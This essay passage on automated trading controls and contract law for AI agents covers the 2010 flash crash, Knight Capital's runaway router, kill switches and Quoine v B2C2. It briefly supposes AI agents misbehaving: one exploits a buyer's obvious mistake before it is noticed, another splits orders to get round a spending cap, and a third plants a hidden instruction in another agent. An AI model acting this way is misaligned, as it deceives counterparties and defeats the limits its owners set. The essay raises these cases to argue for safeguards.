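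The broker does not have to prove that it made a mistake, and proving it may not help. Nasdaq warned in its Federal Register guidance (2006) that a firm's claim to have entered an order wrongly might not be enough, because Nasdaq looked mainly at the price. If the program was supposed to sell 100 shares and sold 1,000 at $39.90, its owner would probably have had to accept the trade. A price test misses many kinds of error, but an official can apply it quickly without finding out whose fault the trade was.

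If the official cancels the trade, neither side has to deliver anything, so the exchange in effect imposes a withdrawal on both. Either side can usually appeal, but FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, which applies the same approach to trades outside the exchanges, makes two exceptions. An officer can make a ruling final at once if so many trades are involved that the market needs certainty, and nobody can appeal a ruling that FINRA makes jointly with another self-regulator, such as an exchange.

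### The 60% line

The normal thresholds did not suit 6 May because the Dow had dropped by more than 5% in a few minutes, so a 5% test would have caught many trades whose prices had simply followed the market. As trading closed, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. if the price was at least 60% away from the last trade at or before 2:40. According to Schapiro, this affected 286 securities. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reported that about 70% of the US-listed securities with cancelled trades were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments but trade like a single share.

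For a share that stood at $40 at 2:40, sales at $16 or less were cancelled. Somebody who had sold 1,000 shares at $16 got them back, and by the close they might have been worth $40,000 again. If so, a seller who got $16.01 a share had lost nearly $24,000, because that sale stood. The two might have used the same kind of order and made the same mistake, a second apart.

Any fixed threshold produces pairs like this. A lower one would have rescued the second seller, but another seller would have just missed the cutoff, and more buyers would have lost their purchases. It is harder to defend the exchanges for choosing 60% after the trading was over. While prices were falling, a buyer willing to pay $15 could not know whether the purchase would stand, which is a reason not to bid when the market badly needs buyers.

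Cancellation could also hurt people who had traded sensibly in the meantime. Suppose someone bought 1,000 shares at $15 and sold them at $38 ten minutes later, for an apparent profit of $23,000. The exchanges would cancel the purchase but not the sale, so the trader would have to deliver 1,000 shares they no longer had. Buying them at $40 would turn the profit into a $2,000 loss, entirely because the trader had relied on a purchase that looked settled.

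The futures market had handled this better in one respect. Its exchange had set a "no bust" range in advance, six points either side for the E-mini, or roughly half a percent. If a chain of automatic sell orders was about to push the price out of that range, the trading system paused. It did so for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., and the price then rebounded. Five seconds is a long time for trading programs, so the pause gave them a chance to place new bids, though this does not prove that it caused the recovery.

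### Today's thresholds and the price bands

The exchanges soon replaced much of the discretion they had used that evening. In June 2010, as the Federal Register (2010) records, Nasdaq proposed to swap its paragraph on "unusual circumstances" and joint rulings for one on events involving at least twenty securities. The thresholds now look like this, with the first four rows from FINRA and the last from Nasdaq:

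| Reference price or event | Normal hours | Outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

With a 30% threshold, the cutoff for the $40 share would have been $28, and the sale at $16.01 would have easily qualified for cancellation. Traders can also look up the percentage beforehand. They still can't be certain of the cutoff, because in the largest events Nasdaq may use a reference price other than the last sale. Using $36 instead of $40 would lower the cutoff by almost $3.

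In normal hours, these thresholds now matter much less, because price bands prevent most such trades. Under the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, the market calculates a share's average price over the previous five minutes and blocks trades too far above or below it. For most large companies' shares the limit is 5%, so if the average is $40, nobody can sell below $38. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so a share can still lose much more than 5% in an afternoon, but it cannot fall from $40 to a penny in one step.

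Exchanges have therefore reduced the scope for cancellation. MIAX Pearl (2022), an exchange, proposed to limit reviews during regular trading because the bands already gave similar protection. Someone who mistakenly sells at $38.10, inside the band, will probably have to accept the loss. But the buyer can rely on the purchase immediately, and traders don't end the day unsure which of their trades will stand.

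### No exchange for the batteries

On 6 May the exchanges could cancel both sides of a trade because brokers had agreed to their rules before trading. If a company's agent orders 40,000 unwanted batteries directly from a supplier's agent, no outside official can cancel the order, because the two companies have given nobody that power. A marketplace could obtain it through its terms of use, but it would need clear rules, since Quoine, a cryptocurrency platform, ended up in court after reversing trades on its own initiative.

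The exchanges also had time to cancel trades before the shares and money changed hands, because share trades in 2010 typically settled three days after they were made. Settlement now takes one business day, which still leaves some time to cancel. The battery supplier, however, may have loaded the lorry by then. The clearance period that Reid and colleagues suggest would give a marketplace a similar delay.

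A reference price is the hardest of these to reproduce. Everyone could see what a share had traded for at 2:40, whereas many business deals involve custom goods, private discounts or terms that nobody else has agreed to. Batteries are easier because a marketplace could collect recent prices, but the agent paid the normal price of $2 each, so the trade would pass any test based on price. A test of quantity would catch the mistake, though the marketplace would have to decide how many times larger than usual an order must be before the buyer is released from it.

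## How Knight Capital failed to stop a program that was still trading

The exchanges' cancellation rules did little to help Knight Capital, an American broker whose software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its senior staff saw unexpected positions building up as the market opened, and they could turn off their own system without anyone's permission. But the program kept trading while technicians looked for the fault, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

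The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, describes the morning in detail. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### The server that a technician missed

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the router once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

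In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

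On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying the flag went to all eight servers. If a customer wanted 300 shares, a server with the new code would buy 300 and stop. The eighth server would keep buying 100 at a time, even after reaching 300, because it no longer had a working counter. A different part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were filled, but it did not pass this on to the router.

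Only 212 customer orders reached the defective code. From these, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. It averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second, of about 100 shares each. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, and would have to buy those shares back.

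### Ninety-seven emails and the wrong fix

Knight had a chance to catch the error before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at about 8:01, its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", after orders for pre-market trading ran into the same fault. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once the market opened, the unwanted shares piled up in an internal account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The monitoring screen showed positions but not the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The screen gave no automatic warnings and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell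 where the new ones were coming from.

Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the system while it ran. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, perhaps because it was the most recent change. But incoming orders still carried the flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight could have turned off the router without understanding the fault. Doing so would have disrupted customers' orders, and the router handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, which might explain some hesitation. But the eventual loss averaged about $10 million for every minute the program ran.

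When the router stopped, Knight still held the positions. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, because the event was large enough for the 30% threshold to apply and few prices had moved that far. According to the SEC, Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks, including moves of more than 10% in 37 of them. Most of the trades were therefore made at unremarkable prices, and the people on the other side had no reason to doubt them.

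### Limits that work before an order leaves

The US already had a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to limit their exposure systematically, with checks that can reject an order before it enters the market. Knight had some controls in other parts of its systems, but very few at the router, the last point before the exchange.

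| Check | What it rejects | What Knight had at the router |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Orders too far from the market price | A 9.5% cap, which did not cover the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening |
| Size | An order, or a burst of orders, that is too large | No comparison of the orders going out with those coming in |
| Duplicates | Repeated copies of the same order | No adequate check |
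| Credit or capital | Orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset total | No firm-wide limit that could block an order |

The capital check would probably have saved Knight the most money. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so if the $2 million limit on the internal account had been able to block orders, it would have stopped the router after about a second. Orders already sent might have added to those positions, but the loss would still have been a tiny fraction of what it was.

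The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) also requires the limits to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer who trades through the broker cannot relax them. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that the broker should be able to show why it picked a particular threshold. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent is a spending cap held in software the agent cannot edit, with a named person who can explain the figure.

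Knight was subject to such a rule but did not follow it. Its compliance staff had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar gaps elsewhere. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the 2012 case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

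The European Union's rules are more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to cap the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. They must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches that limit, the system shuts it off until a designated member of staff turns it on again.

In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published guidance on these limits in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing covers almost exactly what went wrong at Knight, where each trade was harmless by itself. When software splits a large order into small ones, ESMA expects the firm to check the running total as well as each small order, so that a program stuck in a loop cannot exceed the original amount.

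### Who can press the switch

A limit works only on errors that someone anticipated when setting it, so firms also need a way to stop everything. The EU regulation calls this "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges it uses. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so that it doesn't have to stop everyone at once. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision must be able to pull all the orders or any subset of them, though this doesn't require one physical button.

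The US market access rule does not mention a kill switch, but American exchanges offer them. CME Group runs the exchange where the E-mini trades. According to its *Enforcing Kill Switch*, risk managers at both the trading firm and the clearing firm, which guarantees the trading firm's deals, can use CME Group's switch. The clearing firm is a useful backup because it has its own money at stake and is not distracted by trying to repair the software.

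These switches have gaps that a person in a hurry could easily overlook:

- CME Group's *Kill Switch* blocks new orders and cancels most waiting ones, but it leaves mass quotes, which are batches of prices that professional traders post together. It also does not cancel waiting orders while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens.
- If CME's own staff cut off a disruptive connection, the orders already sent through it stay live unless the firm has enabled automatic cancellation, as CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)* explains. Even automatic cancellation leaves orders that the firm marked to stay open until a set date or until cancelled (CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect*).
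- On Cboe's futures exchange, the member or its clearing firm can press the switch, but cancelling waiting orders is optional. Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* notes that the block ends when the system restarts for the next trading session, even if nobody has lifted it.

European exchanges can also cancel a member's waiting orders themselves, but only in certain cases. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) allows it when a member asks because it is technically unable to cancel its own orders, when there are erroneous duplicate orders, or after a suspension by the exchange or the regulator. ESMA proposed an updated version of these exchange rules in its *Final Report on SI notification, volume cap and circuit breakers* (2025).

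Computers can cancel orders very quickly once somebody presses a switch, but people need much longer to notice the problem and decide to press it. The EU regulation requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average pace, the router would have made about 7,400 trades in five seconds. If a manager had then taken two minutes to decide, it would have made nearly 180,000 more.

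Some exchanges therefore let a firm decide in advance what happens when it breaches a trading limit. A New York Stock Exchange filing published by the SEC in 2020 describes optional limits that can trigger a warning, block new orders or cancel existing ones, depending on what the firm has chosen. All orders pass through the checks even if the firm sets no limits, so going without them doesn't make trading faster.

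### Stopping an agent in the middle of a negotiation

An effective kill switch would be harder to build for a purchasing agent, because an exchange holds its members' waiting orders and can cancel them centrally, while an agent's offers are in other companies' systems. Suppose the agent has offered each of three suppliers $8,000 for 4,000 batteries, and plans to take the first acceptance and revoke the other two offers. If somebody shuts the agent down before any of them replies, all three offers stay open and the agent can't revoke them. If every supplier then accepts, the company owes $24,000 for 12,000 batteries.

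The switch therefore has to revoke the agent's offers as well as stop the agent, which requires an up-to-date list of every offer. Revocation may still fail because, under the UNIDROIT rules, it must reach the supplier before the supplier sends its acceptance, and a company generally cannot revoke an offer it promised to keep open until a fixed date.

The switch cannot undo agreements that are already binding, just as stopping Knight's program could not undo its completed trades. This causes most trouble when two deals depend on each other. Suppose a wholesaler's agent buys 4,000 batteries at $2 each, for $8,000, and is about to sell them to a retailer at $2.30 each, for $9,200. If both deals go through, the wholesaler makes $1,200. But suppose somebody halts the agent after the purchase and before the sale, and the retailer buys elsewhere. If the wholesaler can then get only $1.60 a battery,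 it receives $6,400 and loses $1,600, leaving it $2,800 worse off than if the agent had finished.

The risk is greater if the agent sells first. The wholesaler then owes the retailer 4,000 batteries that it does not have. If the price has risen to $2.90 by morning, the wholesaler must pay $11,600 for batteries it sold for $9,200, a loss of $2,400. A wholesaler left with unwanted batteries can lose at most the $8,000 it paid, plus the cost of storing or disposing of them, but there is no limit to what it might have to pay for batteries it has already promised.

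Letting a halted agent complete the second deal is fine if a manager pressed the switch for some unrelated reason, but dangerous if the agent is malfunctioning. Knight's router was also supposed to be completing its customers' orders. It would be safer to pass the unfinished deal to a person, or to a simple program that can only sell up to 4,000 batteries for at least $1.90 each. At $1.90 the wholesaler would lose $400. The EU regulation similarly requires trading firms to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions after shutting an algorithm down.

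The wholesaler could also make its purchase conditional on the sale, so that either both deals bind it or neither does. The supplier would then be holding 4,000 batteries for a customer that might not take them, so it would probably charge for this or refuse.

### The price of a false alarm

Knight's losses are a strong argument for automatic limits, which can act before anyone looks at a screen. But a limit tight enough to stop every error will also stop some good deals. In the example above, a false alarm between the purchase and the sale costs the wholesaler $2,800. Suppose a limit also stops the agent from ordering 40,000 batteries when the wholesaler needs 4,000. If the wholesaler would have had to resell the extra 36,000 at a loss of 40 cents each, the limit saves $14,400. On these figures, the limit saves more than it costs if it stops at least one such error for every five false alarms.

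Few companies know their own ratio. ESMA expects trading firms to count how often each limit is triggered and to use the count when they revise that limit. The firm also has to record whether each alarm was genuine, because otherwise fifty triggers could mean either that the agent is dangerous or that the limit is too low.

ESMA also separates limits into hard and soft blocks. A trader cannot override a hard block, and changing its settings should involve the firm's risk and compliance staff. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who can still proceed, for example by entering the order again. A purchasing agent could have a soft block at 5,000 batteries and a hard one at 10,000. But at 2 a.m. a soft block has the same weakness as a request for approval, and it does very little if the agent is allowed to answer the warning itself.

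In financial markets, a false alarm can affect other people too. If a large firm suddenly pulls all its orders, others may have nobody to trade with, as happened to sellers in May 2010. The EU regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder, and ESMA suggests gradual procedures. A gradual shutdown is hard to reconcile with the demand that a firm be able to cancel all its orders immediately, and a firm with a runaway program would have to choose between the two.

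### Where AI agents come in

Traders and the cryptocurrency business disagree about whether AI agents will soon do this kind of trading, and both have a stake in the answer. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. The cryptocurrency business is more optimistic about agents. In *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain analytics company Nansen, predicts that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028.

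The change may be less visible than either prediction suggests. *Agents are invading. Will it stick?* (Graham, 2026) describes agentic features as becoming common in the software financial firms use for everyday work. According to ESMA's briefing, some firms already use AI, including generative models, to produce trading signals. Conventional software then turns these signals into orders, often with no human involved. A firm could truthfully say that no AI agent places its trades even though an AI model has in effect decided what to buy.

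ESMA advises firms to take such signals into account when they set their limits. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. ESMA says the rules on algorithmic trading apply even if a person approves each order, because an algorithm has still chosen the price, quantity or timing. The briefing is not binding, and the EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

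Knight's router was a simple program that repeated the same mistake, and almost any working limit would have stopped it. Mannix (2026) argues in *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust* that the uncertainty in generative AI calls for a more adversarial approach from risk managers. An AI agent that has to obtain 40,000 batteries but can order only 5,000 at a time might place eight orders, without intending to deceive anyone. ESMA already tells firms to stop traders from splitting up blocked orders this way. A cap on the total for the night would stop a purchasing agent from doing so.

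## Quoine v B2C2 and the law of contracts that no person read

If a purchasing agent's limits fail and a bad deal goes through, contract law decides whether the company has to honour it. The leading judgment is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned trading programs that exchanged two cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate one night in April 2017. The Singapore Court of Appeal held, by four judges to one, that the trades were binding and that the platform should not have reversed them.

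### A changed password

Quoine ran a platform in Singapore where customers traded currencies such as bitcoin and ether. It also traded there as a market-maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others have someone to deal with. Its program copied prices from other exchanges and did about 98% of the platform's market-making. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin. Quoine had disabled the alert that would have reported the fault.

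Over the next six days the existing orders ran out. Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The platform estimated what it would cost them to repay from the few, expensive offers of ether that were left. It wrongly calculated that their collateral no longer covered their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, another market-maker. Its program normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the platform. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the program would keep running if there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for 3,092.517116 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12.4. The platform did not check whether the buyers could pay. Pulsar had about 13.5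 bitcoin, but the platform spent some 3,000 in Pulsar's name.

At 6:15 the next morning B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the transfers, and B2C2 sued.

B2C2's fallback price resembled the stub quotes of May 2010. The American exchanges had rules for cancelling such trades, but Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as "irreversible".

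### Why the majority upheld the trades

Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, first considered whether there was a contract, since nobody had known that a trade was coming or what its price would be. He relied on an English case about insurers whose software quoted prices, accepted risks and issued policies automatically. The insurers were bound by policies they did not yet know about, because they had chosen to do business that way. In the same way, B2C2 and the two buyers had a contract as soon as one program accepted the other's offer.

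Quoine was not a party to these contracts, but it had its own agreement with each customer. The majority held that the word "irreversible" in that agreement applied to Quoine as well as to its customers, so Quoine breached it by reversing the trades. Quoine pointed to a risk notice on its website that mentioned cancelling trades made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that this notice was not part of the agreement, because Quoine had never told customers that the notice changed their terms.

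Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a mistake by only one party. Under Singapore common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Under equity, a more flexible set of rules, a court can set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

The majority thought the buyers had wrongly assumed that the platform would work properly, but had not been mistaken about a term of the contract. The price was exactly what B2C2's program was set to ask, and the platform's program was set to pay the best price available. The judges cited an English case from 1871 about a man who bought new oats thinking they were old. Such a buyer must keep the oats even if the seller notices his error, unless he thinks the seller has promised him old ones.

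The majority then considered what B2C2 knew, in case they were wrong about the first point. B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. Every price could therefore be traced to a decision by Boonen, and the judges examined his state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to profit from such a mistake.

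They concluded that he was not. Boonen had lowered the fallback price twice, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, for reasons the trial judge accepted as legitimate. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely but did not rule it out, and he had never considered how the platform treated borrowers. The trial judge called his choice opportunistic but not sinister. His email came too late to show what he knew when the trades happened, and the majority thought it read like the reaction of someone who had not planned this.

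Quoine also asked the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority called this artificial. The parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results, so the court would not give them "another last look".

The judge did not order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so far by the trial that he thought doing so would cause Quoine substantial hardship. He left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

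### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, agreed that the programs had made contracts, that Quoine's terms gave it no right to cancel them, and that the buyers had not been mistaken about a term. But he thought their mistake was just as fundamental as one about a term, and that equity should therefore allow a court to undo the trades.

He objected most to judging B2C2's knowledge by what Boonen had in mind when he wrote the program. Normally a court looks at what someone knew in the circumstances of the deal. If a seller quotes a price per pound but means per piece, a buyer who knows the market will spot the slip. A programmer working months earlier cannot know what the market will look like when the program trades. Under the majority's test, Boonen would have known of the mistake only if he had foreseen this particular breakdown, or believed that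 every trade that could ever happen at his fallback price would be a mistake.

Lord Mance proposed asking instead what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. If the trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, the court should be able to set the trades aside. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so it could see that nothing extraordinary had happened to the price of ether, and its own email blamed the trades on a breakdown. Lord Mance wrote, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and said that people who use them have not agreed to accept whatever they do.

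He rejected the charge that his test was artificial, because contract law already interprets people's words by what a reasonable person would understand, whatever the speaker privately meant. He also did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, since the same trades could have happened without anyone being at fault, for example if a mouse had chewed through a cable. Quoine's errors were avoidable, but in his view they did not justify one party losing perhaps millions of dollars and the other receiving a windfall.

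Lord Mance's claim that the court could undo the trades without harming anyone is less secure. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had already used nine other exchanges to sell slightly under a third of the bitcoin it received. B2C2 had not argued that these sales should prevent a reversal, so Lord Mance treated them as relevant only to damages. But a firm that has to return bitcoin it has already sold can lose money, as traders could in May 2010 if they had resold shares before the exchanges cancelled their purchases.

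### When the programmer had no particular deal in mind

The majority's reasoning depends on tracing a price back to a programmer's decision. This is much harder with a language model, which can give different answers to the same message. The trial judge expected the law to develop for AI that might be said to have "a mind of its own", but neither he nor the Singapore Court of Appeal said how.

Suppose the supplier's AI agent accepts the order for 40,000 batteries, and the buyer argues that the supplier must have known the order was a mistake. The company that trained the model has never heard of either business. The employee who set up the agent told it to accept any order at $2 or more while stocks lasted, and gave no thought to mistaken orders. If only these people's knowledge counts, the buyer will probably lose.

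The agent's log, however, might contain a note that the quantity is ten times the usual figure and probably an error, followed by a decision to accept quickly before the buyer notices. If a sales clerk had written this, the buyer would have a strong case. But no rule in *Quoine* makes an agent's reasoning count as its owner's knowledge, and a court that wanted to use that reasoning would also have to decide how far to trust it.

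Two legal scholars, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had warned that people who don't know their programs are making a contract can't know of a mistake in it, so automated traders might escape the doctrine. The majority replied that it was enough for a programmer to have foreseen the type of mistake, and that deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge. This test would cover a supplier that tells its agent to snap up oversized orders, but perhaps not one that never thought about them.

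The test could also penalise supervision, because it counts anything the person running the program learns before the contract is made. A supplier that reads its agent's logs and sees it accepting mistaken orders has knowledge that a less careful supplier lacks. Equity reduces the less careful supplier's advantage by counting what it should have known, but the buyer must then prove unconscionable conduct too.

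The battery buyer's argument is stronger than Pulsar's in one respect. The majority found no mistake about the price partly because both programs had done what they were set to do. A company that told its agent to buy 4,000 batteries can argue that the agent didn't follow that instruction, and that the mistake concerns a term of the contract, the quantity. It would still have to show that the supplier knew or should have known about the mistake.

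### Attribution under the US act and the UN model law

Legislators have dealt more fully with whether programs can make contracts than with what happens when they make bad ones. Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (quoted from Ohio's version, as reproduced by the legal database Trellis). The section leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law. So a company cannot escape the battery order just because nobody read it, but section 14 does not settle whether it can escape because the order was a mistake.

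In July 2024 the UN's commission on international trade law, known as UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law is a draft statute that takes effect only where a state enacts it. This one covers both deterministic programs and systems whose output is unpredictable. Article 5 is close to section 14. Under it, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it.

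Under Article 7, an automated action is attributed by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result does not by itself change this. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If the battery buyer rents its purchasing agent from a software company, the order will normally count as the buyer's.

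The guide describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own. This supports treating the order for 40,000 as the company's own act, in which case a cap in the agent's settings would not release the company. But the guide also says that article 7 is not meant to displace the law of agency, so a court might still apply it.

UNCITRAL also considered a rule on whose state of mind matters when a system acts. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it to use. UNCITRAL left the question to judges.

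The closest the model law comes to the dispute in *Quoine* is article 8, which states can leave out. It starts from the principle that those who use an automated system bear the risk of what it does. But unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side cannot rely on an action if two conditions are met:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

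The article covers programming errors and outside interference, as well as surprising output from a system working as designed. It does not cover an employee typing an extra zero into a supplier's website, because a separate UN convention deals with that.

As of 1 September 2026, an overview by UNCITRAL (2026) lists no state that has enacted the model law, though its table of model laws ends with one from 2022. In a note from May, UNCITRAL (2026) calls the uptake of its electronic commerce texts uneven and outlines a plan to combine six of them, including the model law. The Commonwealth has published a model statute to help its members adopt the newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. No court seems to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether a company is bound by a mistaken contract that its AI agent negotiated. *Quoine* may be the closest precedent, but courts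 outside Singapore don't have to follow it.

### Article 8 applied to the ether and the batteries

Pulsar and Mr Tomita would probably have met the first condition. The trial judge accepted that Pulsar had never contemplated trading so far from the market price, and found this understandable. Few people would expect to pay 250 times the going rate, though B2C2 could reply that anyone who buys at the best available price accepts the risk of a bad one.

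The second condition is harder, because B2C2 recognised the error when it saw the trades in the morning, but nobody there was watching when they took place around midnight. The guide ties the first condition to the circumstances at the time of the action but does not fix a time for the second. A court could follow Lord Mance and ask what a reasonable trader would have thought of these trades, or follow the majority and ask what B2C2 could have known while its staff were asleep. Even so, the buyers would have had a better chance than under the majority's test, because article 8 does not require a mistake about a term or an attempt to exploit it.

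Quoine might not have benefited from article 8. B2C2 could have argued that the word "irreversible" was an agreement to exclude the article. The article also applies between the parties to a contract, and Quoine was not a party to the trades. The majority had assumed, without deciding, that Quoine could use the buyers' mistake as its own defence.

In the battery example, the first condition depends partly on the cap. A company that limited its agent to $10,000 could hardly have expected an order for $80,000, unless it knew that the agent had ignored its limits before. If the cap was $100,000, the supplier could argue that the company had allowed for orders of this size. The company would answer that it expected such an order only when it needed the stock.

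The supplier's knowledge is likely to be the bigger obstacle. The price was the normal $2, and a customer might order ten times its usual quantity because it is launching a product or expects a shortage. A new supplier would have no reason to be suspicious, but a long-standing one might, especially as its agent could check the order history almost instantly. If the supplier's agent had caused the order by planting a hidden instruction, the supplier could not plausibly deny knowing that the order was unexpected.

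Suppose the supplier's agent asks the buyer's agent to confirm the quantity, and it does. The supplier now has good reason to think the order is intentional. But the same misread spreadsheet could have produced both the order and the confirmation, so the confirmation may be no more reliable than the order. Confirmation from a person would be better evidence.

Lord Mance's test would probably not help the company either. A reasonable trader who saw an order for 40,000 batteries at the usual price might wonder about it, but would not immediately conclude that something had broken.

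### Reliance, supervision and windfalls

The case for holding principals to their agents' deals starts with reliance. A supplier that has begun to fill an order should not have to pay for a mistake it could not see. If buyers could easily disown such orders, suppliers would wait before shipping or charge more to cover the risk.

Holding principals to their agents' contracts also gives them a reason to supervise. The company chooses its agent, sets the limits and can test both before using them, while the supplier usually sees only the messages. Quoine could have left its alert on and checked that customers had enough bitcoin before spending it. Because Quoine reversed the trades itself, B2C2 claimed damages from Quoine, the firm that had been careless. If Quoine had let the trades stand, Pulsar would have owed nearly 3,000 bitcoin because someone else forgot to update a password.

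Careful supervision cannot prevent every error, though, and the size of the loss may have little to do with how careless anyone was. B2C2 stood to gain about 3,080 bitcoin more than its ether was worth, and it had done nothing to earn the difference. If the law protects such gains, sellers have a reason to leave absurd offers in the market in case a faulty program accepts one. The majority's test deters a programmer who plans this, but a seller who says the offers are only a precaution may be hard to catch. AI agents could make this easier by posting such offers in thousands of places at once.

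The argument for releasing the principal is therefore strongest when the error is obvious from the deal itself and the other side has not yet acted on the deal. Lord Mance's test covers roughly these cases only, so most principals would remain bound and still have good reason to watch their agents. The test would do little for a principal that reacts slowly. B2C2's program had sold almost a third of the bitcoin before Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and a faster program might have sold all of it by then.

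## Contract terms that let a company disown or ratify its agent's deal

The majority in *Quoine* would not let the parties revisit their trades, partly because they had not agreed to allow it. Companies that plan to trade through agents can agree on this in advance, and could use the clauses that Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*. The two law professors are working for the European Law Institute, an association that proposes legal reforms, together with UNCITRAL. Their draft of 28 May 2026 is the seventh version, and the Institute has not yet approved it. The project runs until March 2027, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

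Two companies that trade regularly could put the clauses in a framework agreement covering all their later orders, or a marketplace could put them in its terms of use. Like the UN model law, the draft first makes each company bear the legal effects of its agent's actions. The companies can then choose to add an exception for "unexpected outcomes". An outcome that is merely unwanted does not qualify, so a company whose agent agrees to pay $2.20 for a battery that a better negotiator would have got for $2 is still bound by that price.

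### Three definitions of an unexpected outcome

The draft offers three definitions, and the choice affects whether the order for 40,000 batteries is covered.

One definition covers any action outside the parameters or purposes written into the contract. If the framework agreement limits the buyer's agent to 10,000 batteries an order, both sides can see that 40,000 is too many. But somebody has to think of the limit beforehand. If the agreement only says the agent may "buy batteries", an order for 40,000 is within its terms.

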